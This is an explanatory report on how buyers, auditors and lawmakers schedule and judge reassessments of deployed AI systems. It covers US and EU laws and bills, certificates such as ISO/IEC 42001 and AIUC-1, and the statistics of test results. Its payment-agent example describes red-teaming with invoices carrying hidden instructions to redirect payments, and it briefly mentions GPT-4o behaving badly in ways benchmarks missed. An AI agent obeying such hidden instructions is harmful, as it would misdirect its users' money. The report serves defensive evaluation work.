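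Testing every day would catch the fault sooner but would cause about ten false alarms a year. Lowering the limit to nine errors would raise the weekly chance of catching the fault to 68% but more than double the number of false alarms.

A cheaper solution is to respond to an alarm with a second short test and order the full evaluation only if the scribe fails that test too. The hospital would then pay for an unnecessary evaluation about once in 24 years. The average time to confirm a doubled error rate would rise to a little over three weeks, so clinicians should check the notes more carefully after the first alarm. For a fault that could kill a patient, the hospital might prefer to suspend the scribe at once and accept the false alarms.

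The scribe's supplier can add an even cheaper check before these. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* describes a method that finds "border inputs", prompts on which a tiny change to the model greatly alters the mix of answers. Repeating these prompts reveals subtle changes at about one thirtieth of the cost of alternative methods, and the method was tested on 131 endpoints. It detects that a model has changed but not whether it got worse, so it is best used to decide when to run the regression test.

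These checks would miss a problem that nobody thought to check for, as happened with GPT-4o. So the hospital should also count complaints from clinicians and patients, and decide in advance how many in one week will trigger a reassessment.

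## What laws and bills require, and how often

Buyers choose most of their own intervals and triggers for reassessment, but lawmakers have begun to set some for developers. The American laws and bills mostly cover companies that train the most capable models, so they could apply to the in-house frontier model but not to the payment agent or the hospital's scribe. European Union law also covers high-risk uses, and New York City law covers hiring tools. The table shows the laws and bills as they stood in early December 2026.

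| Instrument | Status | Who is covered | What is assessed, and by whom | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Developer reviews its safety framework and summarises risk from internal use | Review every year; summary every 3 months or on another schedule the developer sets |
| California SB 1119 | Signed September 2026 | Operators of companion chatbots | Operator assesses risks; independent auditor checks child safety compliance | Risk assessment every year; audits yearly in an April version of the bill |
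| New York RAISE Act | Enacted, takes effect January 2027 | As SB 53 | Developer reviews its safety framework | Every year; no outside audit |
| New York A11636/S10373 | Pending | As SB 53 | Outside verifier checks compliance with the framework | Every year |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026, audits from January 2028 | As SB 53 | Outside auditor checks compliance and internal controls | Every year |
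| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Pending | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending in 36 months | Outside auditor checks compliance with the framework; developer summarises risk from internal use | Audit every year; summary every 3 months or on an agreed schedule |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Pending | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending in 36 months | As for large developers, and a licensed verifier judges whether safeguards are adequate | Verifier's report at least every 6 months |
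| Great American AI Act | Draft, since split up | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Licensed verifier checks compliance and adequacy | Every 6 months, or more often if the regulator requires |
| EU AI Act, Article 44 | In force; high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | High-risk systems that need an outside certificate | Approved outside body | Certificate lasts up to 4 years for listed uses, 5 for AI in regulated products |
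| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Signatories whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk | Developer updates its report; outside evaluators test the model | Report every 6 months for the most capable models, with exceptions; outside tests with each full assessment, unless exempt |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Enforced since July 2023 | Employers that use automated hiring tools | Independent auditor checks for bias | Within the year before use |

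### California, New York and Illinois

The three state laws on frontier models share most of their design. Each applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). These developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and review it on a set schedule. They must also publish a report on each new or substantially modified model by the time they release it.

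SB 53 also covers models that only a developer's staff use. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets in writing, the developer must send California's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. As with Anthropic's Risk Reports, the deadline applies to reporting, not testing. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires a developer to have anyone outside the company check its work.

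Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of large AI developers. From January 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the law and whether its internal controls work. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. A developer that fails to have the audit done can face a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

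These yearly audits check compliance and internal controls, which change more slowly than a model's capabilities. Yearly audits would be too infrequent for capabilities. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, it would grow about 27-fold between the signing of the Illinois law and the day its audit requirement takes effect. The greater weakness of these audits is that a developer with an undemanding framework could pass by following it.

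Under a pending New York bill, S10373 (New York State Senate, 2026), a verifier would report each year on where a developer's framework is too vague to check, whether redactions are lawful, and whether the developer's statements about catastrophic risk conflict with the findings. The verifier would publish its own summary, which gives the developer less control over how the public learns the result. The Assembly version, A11636 (New York State Assembly, 2026), has the same text. If neither version passes by the end of the year, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill in the new session.

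California's SB 1119 determines which systems it covers by their use instead of computing power. It applies to companion chatbots, including those from companies far too small for SB 53. Mondaq reports that it requires yearly risk assessments and independent child safety audits. The April version called for yearly audits, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. A later version, summarised by CalMatters, would also require operators, from July 2027, to assess the risks to children before offering a new or substantially modified chatbot.

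### The federal bills

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026). It would have required every frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private assessor licensed by the government, for two audits a year. Each audit would have covered compliance and whether the safeguards were good enough. The regulator would have written criteria for more frequent audits or continuous oversight.

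DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the draft act's audit and transparency sections would have expired after three years. The first audit would have been due by the end of year one and others every six months after that, so a developer might have had only four audits before the third anniversary. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that the sponsors then broke up the draft, and the rules for frontier developers went into a separate bill.

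That bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), has two tiers. It counts both revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months, so it can cover a company before its products earn much. A start-up that had earned $100 million and spent $2 billion on AI development in that period would count as large, even though its revenue would be below the state laws' threshold. A company that earned $600 million a year and had spent only $800 million on AI would exceed the state threshold but would not count as large under the bill.

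Large developers would need a yearly outside audit of whether they followed their own frameworks. Very large ones would also need an IVO to judge whether their frameworks, governance and safeguards were adequate, based on whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The IVO would choose how often to report based on the "nature, severity, and evolution" of the risks, but would have to report at least every six months.

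The bill would also let the Under Secretary for AI Security, a new official in the Commerce Department, order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after an incident or a substantial modification. If an IVO concluded that an earlier finding was no longer valid, it would have seven days to report this. The developer and the IVO would then have up to 21 days to send the Under Secretary the developer's response and the IVO's opinion on it, so the whole process could take four weeks. For an imminent catastrophic risk, the IVO would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

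The seven days start only when the IVO reaches its conclusion, so an IVO that looked at the company twice a year could miss a change for months without breaking the deadline. The FRONTIER Act does call for "ongoing assessment" and gives the IVO access to records, staff and systems on request, so how soon the IVO notices a change depends largely on how actively it uses that access.

An IVO's work would cover internal use as well as public releases. All large developers would also send the Under Secretary a summary of catastrophic risks from internal use every three months. They would need the Under Secretary's agreement to change that schedule, whereas in California the developer only has to give notice. A quarterly summary could arrive before the fourfold safety margin in the earlier example ran out, even at 81-fold growth, but a six-monthly report might be too late.

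The bill would give the Under Secretary 180 days to write the licensing rules. Very large developers would have at least a year to hire an IVO after the first suitable one got its licence. If licensing took six months and the first report another six, that report would arrive about two and a half years after the bill became law.

The compute threshold could also become less useful. As training becomes more efficient, models with capabilities that worry lawmakers today could take fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, and the Under Secretary could raise the threshold but not lower it.

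The bill is still in committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new third-party audit and incident reporting duties on AI developers, and its sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* lists the Illinois law among the bill's targets. On 19 November Trahan outlined a revision that would let stronger state laws remain in force. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) reports that the revision would also expand independent verification and let federal officials order developers to fix inadequate safeguards.

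By late November the sponsors had not released the new text (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January, and Democrats will then control both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Rep. Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, is drafting his own bill on testing and auditing (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). The six-month limit is therefore best read as a serious proposal that may well change.

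### The European Union

Article 44 of the EU AI Act sets the longest intervals in the table. A certificate from a notified body, an outside assessor that a national authority has approved, can last up to four years for the high-risk uses the Act lists and five years for AI in regulated products. The body can extend it for the same period after a reassessment.

A substantial modification requires a new assessment whatever date is on the certificate, so the five-year lifetime is meant for systems that stay within what the first assessment anticipated. This matters for a product whose supplier replaces the model three times a year, since it could go through 15 versions in five years. The rule gives little protection against other causes of outdated results, such as less careful users or better elicitation. For these, the Act relies more on the provider's own monitoring after sale.

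Most listed uses never get such a certificate. The provider of a hiring tool, for example, does its own conformity assessment. Outside assessment is required mainly for some biometric systems. The high-risk duties haven't started, so nobody yet knows how well these certificate lifetimes will work.

The EU treats the most capable general-purpose models separately. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, one-tenth of the American threshold. Developers can follow the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they meet their duties under the Act, which apply whether or not they sign the Code.

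Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards. They must update the report when they have reason to think its case for the model's safety no longer holds, for example because of a serious incident or a better way of eliciting capabilities. For their most capable models, they must also update it at least every six months. They can skip this scheduled update if the model's capabilities, behaviour and uses haven't changed, if they will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with one already assessed.

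The first exception is the hardest to apply, because a developer that doesn't look for newly discovered abilities may sincerely believe that nothing has changed.

The Code calls for independent outside evaluators in addition to the developer's own tests. A developer can go without them if it searches early and finds nobody qualified, or if the model is about as safe as a reference model, or safer. To use the second exemption, the developer must show that the new model scores at most negligibly higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, and that the developer knows of no other difference likely to raise the risk.

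This saves scarce evaluators from testing every small variant of a model. Several small steps could still add up, as with the monthly patches in the last section. The Code limits this by requiring that a reference model either went through the full assessment itself or was on the market before the Code was published, so a developer can't compare each exempt model with the exempt one before it. But the exemption still depends on benchmarks, and GPT-4o showed that a model can do well on standard tests while behaving badly in ways they don't measure.

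### New York City's yearly bias audit

New York City has one of the few fixed intervals for reassessing AI that have been in force long enough to study. Under Local Law 144, an employer may not use an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

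For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and racial or ethnic group, and for combinations of them:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate for the group}}{\text{selection rate for the most selected group}}$$

If a tool passes 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can meet its audit duty with a poor result, although ordinary discrimination law still applies.

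In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Both figures are under 5%, but they don't establish how many employers broke the law. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. The share of covered employers that had published an audit would be about 9% if half of the 391 used a covered tool, but about 90% if only one in 20 did.

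Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8, a common rule of thumb in American discrimination cases. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results had a reason to decide that the law didn't cover them. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell a violation from an exemption, which is the problem the study's title refers to.

Later findings make widespread exemption a less convincing explanation. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied mainly on complaints but had received only two in about two years. When the auditors made test calls about hiring tools to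 the city's helpline, three quarters were sent to the wrong place.

New York City has learned little about whether a year is the right interval between audits, because few employers published an audit at all. Few did because the law's scope was vague and its enforcement was weak. The frontier laws avoid part of this problem by using numerical thresholds, and both Illinois and the FRONTIER Act require large developers to register. A regulator with a list of perhaps a dozen companies can notice a missing audit much more easily than one responsible for every employer in New York.

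### Who should choose the interval

The main advantage of an interval fixed in law is that anyone can tell when a developer has missed a deadline. A developer can't delay an assessment by arguing that its models are progressing slowly this year, and assessors can plan their staffing. A fixed interval also protects assessors from pressure to report less often. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer chooses and pays its IVO, so an IVO that wanted more frequent reports than its rivals might lose the contract.

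The argument for letting the assessor set the interval is that the right interval changes faster than the law. In the earlier example, doubling the rate of progress cut the longest safe interval from 4.6 months to 24 days. Illinois allowed almost 18 months just between signing its law and requiring audits. Lawmakers can also drop a fixed interval before anyone uses it. Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required yearly impact assessments of high-risk systems, but in May the governor signed a replacement based on notices. According to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), the privacy group EPIC complained that the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

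The FRONTIER Act sets a maximum of six months between reports and lets the IVO report more often. This seems better than relying on a fixed interval or the IVO's discretion alone, because even a timid IVO must report every six months. But six months is longer than the 4.6 months in the slower case, so the approach works only if IVOs choose to report more often. They have one strong reason to do so under the bill, because an IVO can lose its licence if models it verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix. However, it would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm except in cases of wilful misconduct, so losing its licence is the main penalty it faces.

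Regulators could strengthen this without setting a new interval. The bill lets them add to what each report must contain, so they could require the IVO to state the date of its next report and the safety margin and growth rate that justify that date. An IVO that chose six months would then have to defend its choice in writing, and the Under Secretary could order an earlier assessment if the reasons were weak.

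## Deciding whether to accept an outside evaluation or certificate

Laws like the one in Illinois will produce more outside reports on AI systems, but each buyer still has to decide whether a report can replace its own tests. A competent, honest report may describe last year's version, or the product in somebody else's hands. The buyer should decide separately for each claim it needs to rely on, because one report can settle some claims and leave others open. Seven questions cover most of what can go wrong:

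| Question | What to check | Usual outcome if the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Is it the same system and version? | Model, prompts, tools and safeguards tested, against those on sale now | Reject for every claim that depends on the changed parts |
| Is it the same claim? | What the assessor measured, against what the buyer needs to know | Accept for the part it covers |
| Are the conditions of use the same? | Users, data, languages and permissions | Supplement with a local test |
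| Is it recent enough? | Date of the tests (not of the certificate) and what has changed since | Supplement, or reject if too much has changed |
| Were the method and access adequate? | Number and kind of tests, time allowed, what the assessor could see | Supplement with a stronger test |
| Is the assessor independent and competent? | Who paid, other business with the supplier, relevant experience | Reject, unless the buyer can rerun a sample |
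| Is the full report available, with its exceptions? | All findings, including faults the supplier has since fixed | Reject until the supplier provides it |

A buyer that accepts a report relies on it until the next scheduled reassessment or trigger. A buyer that accepts it in part relies on it for some claims and treats the others as untested. A buyer that supplements it does not rely on a claim until a specific extra test or safeguard is in place. A buyer that rejects it treats the claim as having no evidence behind it, although the report may still help in planning new tests.

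A buyer can usually answer the first four questions in an hour using the report and a description of the current product. Judging the method may require hiring an expert, which wastes money if the report covers the wrong version.

### Conditions that banks have to meet

European banks already have to ask most of these questions. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is the EU law on how financial companies manage technology risk, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1773* (2024) sets detailed rules for technology services that support a bank's critical or important functions. The basic method is an audit by the bank itself or by an auditor it appoints. Where appropriate, the bank can also use certificates and the supplier's audit reports, but only if it:

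- is satisfied with the supplier's audit plan
- ensures that the scope covers the systems and key controls that the bank has identified, and that legal requirements are met
- keeps assessing the content thoroughly and checks that it isn't obsolete
- ensures that future versions will cover the key systems and controls too
- is satisfied with the assessor's aptitude
- is satisfied that the assessor worked to widely recognised standards and tested whether the key controls operate effectively
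- has a contractual right to ask, reasonably often, for the scope to include other systems
- has a contractual right to carry out its own audits, alone or pooled with other customers.

Half of these conditions concern later reports or the contract, so a buyer has to negotiate them before signing. Once the product is in daily use, the supplier has less reason to agree to an audit.

Even a bank that meets all eight conditions "shall not over time rely solely" on such documents. The European Banking Authority (EBA) took the same approach in its 2019 guidelines on outsourcing. *Guidelines on outsourcing*, a presentation on those guidelines (Rummel, 2019), explains that the bank must carry out its own audit or appoint its own external auditor. The DORA rules don't specify a number of years, so a bank has to choose one and be ready to defend it.

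The EBA published replacement guidelines in September 2026. According to Dillon Eustace's *Beyond Outsourcing* (2026), they cover only non-technology services, have no start date yet, and will have a two-year transition. A bank that rents an AI agent over the internet would normally follow DORA instead. A hospital isn't bound by either set of rules but could copy the eight conditions into its own contracts.

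DORA is stricter about scope than about independence. It lets banks use reports from the supplier's own internal auditors, which count as first-party evidence in ISO/IEC terms. That seems reasonable for a bank that also does its own audits of the supplier, but risky for a small buyer that never will.

### SOC 2 reports and the customer's share of the work

Many suppliers of online services offer a SOC 2 report, which gives an accounting firm's opinion on the supplier's controls over security and sometimes over matters such as availability or privacy. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed and in place on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months. For example, a Type 1 report could describe a rule that the supplier removes a departing employee's access within a day. For a Type 2 report, the auditor would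 check when a sample of departed employees lost access. DORA requires tests of operating effectiveness, so a Type 1 report alone is not enough.

The period covered by a Type 2 report ends before the buyer reads the report. Suppliers often cover the gap with a "bridge letter", in which they state that there have been no material changes since the period ended. This statement comes from the supplier alone and involves no additional testing.

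SOC 2 reports also list controls that the customer has to operate. A scribe's supplier may be able to keep strangers out of patient notes only if the hospital closes the accounts of staff who leave and requires a second login step. If the hospital does neither, the notes can be exposed even if the auditor's opinion is correct. The report may also exclude companies that the supplier depends on, such as the one that runs the scribe's underlying model. The hospital would then need separate evidence from that company.

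A favourable opinion can come with exceptions. The auditor might find that two of 25 departing employees kept their access for a month and still conclude that the controls as a whole worked. Some suppliers share only the SOC 3 report, a short public version that leaves out the detailed tests and results. A buyer needs those details to judge whether an exception affects its own data.

SOC 2 has a larger gap for AI agents. The security specialist Lenny Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that its scope doesn't include risks specific to agents, such as prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in text the agent will read.

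### ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1

ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for an organisation's AI management system, which is the set of policies, responsibilities and procedures it uses to run its AI work. To earn the certificate, an organisation must show an outside auditor that it assesses risks and effects on people, carries out internal audits and corrects problems. It decides which of the standard's listed controls apply to it and must justify leaving any out. Certificates normally last three years, with yearly surveillance audits.

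The standard sets no pass mark for a model's accuracy or safety. A certified company could sell a scribe that omits one dose in 20, as long as its procedures for finding and handling such faults met the standard. It could also replace the underlying model the day after the audit without losing the certificate. The certificate gives a buyer some reason to believe that the supplier will record that replacement and has somebody responsible for reviewing it. The buyer should first check the scope, though, since the certificate may cover only one office or product line.

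AIUC-1, which the start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched in 2025, assesses a specific agent deployment, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 covers the organisation, according to *What is AIUC-1* (Sigman, 2026). Sigman works for Schellman, a firm that audits against both standards. According to Schellman (2026), AIUC tests the agent every three months with thousands of adversarial scenarios, while the auditor collects other evidence. Sensiba (2026), another auditor, describes that evidence as the agent's production code, configuration and logs. Operational, legal and technical controls are reviewed every year.

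This largely answers the questions about version, claim and date. But the standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the supplier decides which agent to certify and with which tools and data. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered. He also suggests asking for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. If the supplier replaces the model just after one quarterly test, customers could use the new version for almost three months before the next test.

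A supplier can also meet some of the controls on safety and harm to society with documents alone, so a buyer who cares about those should ask what AIUC tested. According to Sigman, AIUC helps the supplier find and fix gaps before the tests. The fixes are good for customers, but a clean final result shows how the agent did after that help. AIUC also wrote the standard, issues the certificates, accredits the auditors and sells insurance for certified agents. Its founders argue that the insurance gives it a reason to be strict, since failures by certified agents would cost it money.

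### How much the auditor takes on trust

Two auditors can reach the same conclusion with very different access to the company. One may have read documents that the company selected, while the other chose what to inspect and questioned the engineers. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell such audits apart.

At AAL-1, which Brundage and colleagues describe as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company, and their conclusions mainly cover a particular system. If the company provides a special copy of the model for testing, the auditors may have to take its word that customers get the same one. AAL-2 involves more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the company. The top two levels are not yet feasible. At AAL-3 auditors would take still less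 for granted, and at AAL-4 they could rule out materially significant deception by the company.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI, which they define as models and systems no more than a year behind the best. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced frontier companies. The level rates the audit, not the safety of the system. An AAL-2 audit could find that a company's safeguards are terrible, and a buyer should trust that finding more than the same finding from an AAL-1 audit. Srivastava similarly records how independent the evidence is separately from how well a control has been shown to work.

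How much an auditor can acceptably take on trust depends partly on what the buyer can check itself. A hospital can test whether an AI scribe catches allergies, so it loses little if the supplier's auditor took that on trust. But it cannot check whether the model's developer protects the model from theft, so it should want the highest available level of assurance for that claim.

Within a given level, an auditor can also confirm a developer's test results in different ways. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of leading developers, describes three. In replication, assessors rerun the tests, most often those that gave surprising results or came close to a danger threshold. This can reveal scoring errors, but assessors need a near-identical version of the model and the original prompts and scoring rules, all of which are often hard to get.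 In a methodology review, assessors ask whether the tests measure the right thing. They might find that a biology test measures textbook knowledge rather than the ability to make a weapon, but they wouldn't notice if someone ran the test incorrectly. In a holistic review, assessors examine the reasoning from the results to the conclusion that the model is safe. A supplier that advertises "independently confirmed" results should be able to tell buyers which of these the assessor did.

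### How many clean trials are enough

Many reports rest on a clean result, meaning that a tester made *n* attempts and saw no failures. If the true failure rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of this is $(1-p)^n$. To support a rate below *p* at 95% confidence, the tester needs enough attempts to push that chance down to 5%:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

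The requirement rises quickly as the acceptable rate falls, and a single failure raises it by more than half:

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

(Srivastava's figures for the refund agent are a little higher than this formula gives because they match a stricter confidence level of 97.5%.)

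An AI scribe that omits an allergy from one note in 1,000 would pass a 100-note test nine times in ten. In a hospital that produces 2,000 notes a week, it would make that error about twice a week.

The formula gives the best case, because real test sets contain near-duplicates. Suppose a tester takes 30 attacks and rewords each one 100 times, making 3,000 trials. The usual correction for clustered samples is

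$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where *m* is the number of rewordings per attack and *ρ* measures how alike their results are, from 0 to 1. With *ρ* at 0.5, the 3,000 trials are worth about 59 independent ones, which support only a rate below 5%. Imperfect grading has a similar effect. If the grading program overlooks half the failures, 299 clean trials support a rate below 2% instead of 1%.

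Suppliers can also choose which results to show. An agent with a 10% failure rate has a 4.7% chance of passing all 29 trials in a test. If its supplier commissions five such tests, there is a 21% chance that the agent passes at least one, and the supplier can publish only that result. This is a good reason to ask for the results of every test of the version, including those run before a fix.

To interpret a large test total, a buyer needs the number of failures in each risk category. ElevenLabs' *What is AIUC-1* reports that the company's voice agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories to earn an AIUC-1 certificate. If the tests were spread evenly, each category would have about 417. That is enough to support a failure rate below about 0.7% in any category where the tests were independent and the agents passed all of them. A company that builds its own agent on a platform like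 ElevenLabs must also ask how closely the tested agents resemble its own.

### A certificate and an old red-team report

A manufacturer wants to use the payment agent from the earlier sections to pay its suppliers' invoices. The agent's seller provides an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a seven-month-old red-team report. For the report, outside testers hid instructions in 300 invoices telling the agent to pay a different account, and the agent followed none of them. The report covers version 3, but the seller now offers version 4, which runs on a different model.

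The manufacturer needs evidence for three claims. The first is that the seller notices and fixes problems. The manufacturer accepts the certificate as evidence for this claim after checking that it covers the payment agent. The certificate replaces a long questionnaire about governance but doesn't show how the agent handles a dishonest invoice.

The second claim is that a server outside the model enforces a daily payment limit of $10,000. The testers also tried to exceed it by every route the agent can use to send money, and failed. The server refuses over-limit payments whichever model requests them, so the age of the report matters less here. The manufacturer accepts this claim once it has confirmed from the seller's change records that the server code and the agent's payment routes are the same as in version 3. The manufacturer also tries one over-limit payment by each route, which takes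 an afternoon.

The third claim, that the agent ignores hidden instructions, depends heavily on the model. Under R-BED's table, a major change to a component on which the evidence critically depends makes the evidence invalid, so the manufacturer rejects the 300 clean trials as evidence about version 4. The full report also shows that 280 of the invoices were PDF files and only 20 were emails, but the manufacturer gets most of its invoices by email. Even for version 3, 20 clean email trials are consistent with a failure rate of up to 14%.

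How much new testing the manufacturer needs depends on how much a failure could cost. Suppose five invoices with hidden instructions arrive each year, and staff check the account every evening, so one successful attack costs at most $10,000. The expected loss is about $7,000 a year at a 14% failure rate and $500 at 1%, so about 300 clean trials on version 4 would be enough for most buyers. Without the limit, an attacker could empty the $2 million account. A 1% failure rate would mean an expected loss of $100,000 a year, and it would take about 3,000 clean trials to show that the loss was no more than about $10,000. With evidence that the limit works, the manufacturer therefore needs only a tenth as many trials.

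These calculations underestimate attackers, who look for whatever works and reuse it. The testers should therefore write new attacks as well as repeat the old ones.

Overall, the manufacturer decides to supplement the existing evidence with new tests. It pays for 300 emailed attacks on version 4 in its own configuration, and until the results arrive, the agent only prepares payments for a person to approve. If all the attacks fail, the agent can start paying invoices within the limit. The result no longer applies once the seller next changes the model. If the seller had refused to share the full report or allow new tests, the manufacturer should have rejected the evidence and probably the product.

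### Whether bad findings deserve a lower bar

Suppose one of the 300 attacks on version 3 had worked. The manufacturer should assume that version 4 has the same weakness until somebody tests it, but shouldn't count the 299 failed attacks in version 4's favour. This apparent double standard is justified because the seller can easily answer a specific bad finding by running the same attack on the new version, while a buyer can't get the old version's safety back by asking for it.

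Accepting a bad finding also requires less trust in the person who reports it. If a stranger sends the hospital a recording that makes the scribe omit an allergy, staff can play the recording and check. A clean result depends on what the tester did and didn't try, so the reader has to trust the tester's skill and honesty.

Whether to act on a report also depends on costs. In the earlier hospital example, an unnoticed fault did $640,000 of harm a year, or $80,000 over the average month and a half left before the next quarterly evaluation. If checking the stranger's report costs $500, it is worth doing even if the report has only about a 0.6% chance of being right. Suppose pausing the scribe for a week costs $4,000 in clinicians' time, while the fault does about $12,300 of harm a week. The pause is then worthwhile if the chance that the report is right exceeds about a third.

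A buyer should need very little evidence to look into a bad finding, more to act on it before anyone has confirmed it, and as much for a lasting rejection as for acceptance. Anyone, including a competitor, can send a false report, and a failure on one version under unusual settings may not apply to the buyer's system.

Buyers who reject every product with a bad finding will get less information, because suppliers would look for more lenient testers or publish only summaries. In November FIOR, a British company whose AI Gateway controls what AI agents may do, announced the results of an outside security assessment. According to Biometric Update's *FIOR AI agent gateway receives UK cyber resilience assessment*, the assessors examined 72 claims about version 26.2, and their published report lists no unmet claims and one area of doubt, about accessibility. A buyer who held that doubt against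 FIOR and preferred a rival with no published findings would give suppliers a reason not to publish. More testing can also offset a recorded failure, since one failure in 4,742 trials is about as reassuring as none in 2,995.

### Shared certificates and shared mistakes

The 50 hospitals in the earlier example save $24.5 million by sharing one $500,000 audit. But suppose each audit has a 20% chance of missing a serious fault. On average, ten hospitals would miss the fault whether they shared an audit or not, but sharing one means a 20% chance that all 50 miss it. With separate audits, at least one hospital would almost certainly find the fault and could warn the others.

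Many investors similarly relied on the same inflated credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Zeltser compares AIUC-1's business model to that of the rating agencies, which took payment from the companies they rated.

The hospitals could commission a second shared audit with different methods. If its misses were independent of the first, the chance that both miss the fault would be 4%, and each hospital would pay another $10,000. A cheaper option is for every hospital to accept the shared audit and do a small check of its own. Even if each check has only a 5% chance of finding the fault, the chance that at least one of the 50 finds it is

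$$1-0.95^{50} \approx 0.92$$

Together with the shared audit, this leaves a 1.5% chance that everyone misses it. At $1,000 a check, the hospitals would spend $50,000 in total, compared with $500,000 for a second audit.

The calculation assumes that the checks fail independently, so the hospitals should use different checks. Some could compare notes with recordings, while others test the system on regional accents or children's consultations.

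Pooled audits, which DORA allows, keep some of the savings and give customers more control. The customers organise the audit jointly and carry it out themselves or appoint somebody to do it, so they can change its scope from year to year. Buyers who depend on the supplier's certificate have to ask the supplier to change the scope. Either way, the hospitals need an agreement to report faults to one another promptly, because a fault that one hospital finds and quietly works around will still be present at the other 49.

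## Who may issue evidence that others accept

The question about the assessor's independence and competence is the hardest of the seven for a buyer to answer. A hospital can compare version numbers, but it can't sit in on an auditor's work or find out how many faults the auditor missed elsewhere. Most industries leave this check to another body, which approves assessors on behalf of everyone who reads their certificates.

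### The chain behind a certificate

Suppose the scribe's supplier holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. A certification body, usually a private company, audited the supplier against the standard and issued the certificate. An accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain or ANAB in the United States, checks the certification body by reading its files and watching its auditors at work. Accreditation bodies also evaluate one another, and those that pass sign an arrangement to treat each other's accreditations as equivalent. The International Accreditation Forum set up the arrangement for this kind of certificate. An English hospital can therefore use a certificate from a certification body accredited in Japan without studying Japanese accreditation, as long as the arrangement covers that type of certificate.

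ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets general rules for bodies that certify management systems. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds rules for AI, including what auditors must know about the technology and how to calculate how long an audit should take. ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, came out in December 2023, so the first certificates were issued before the AI-specific rules for certifiers existed. A buyer should check that the auditor's accreditation covers AI management systems, because a firm accredited for information security could sell an AI certificate that no accreditation body has reviewed.

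Accreditation can't make up for the standard's lack of a pass mark for accuracy, because nobody in this chain tests the scribe.

Under the EU's AI Act, a notifying authority in each member state assesses organizations that apply to become notified bodies and monitors the ones it approves. An applicant can start work unless the European Commission or another member state objects within two weeks if it has an accreditation certificate, or within two months if it relies on other documents. Its certificates are then valid throughout the EU. A notified body must be independent of the system's provider, the provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system, and it can't sell consultancy that would compromise its independence.

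The Act also limits the harm to honest customers when a notified body loses its designation. Certificates that the body issued properly can stay valid for nine months if a national authority confirms that the systems pose no risk to health, safety or fundamental rights and another notified body takes responsibility for them.

### California's register and its voluntary tier

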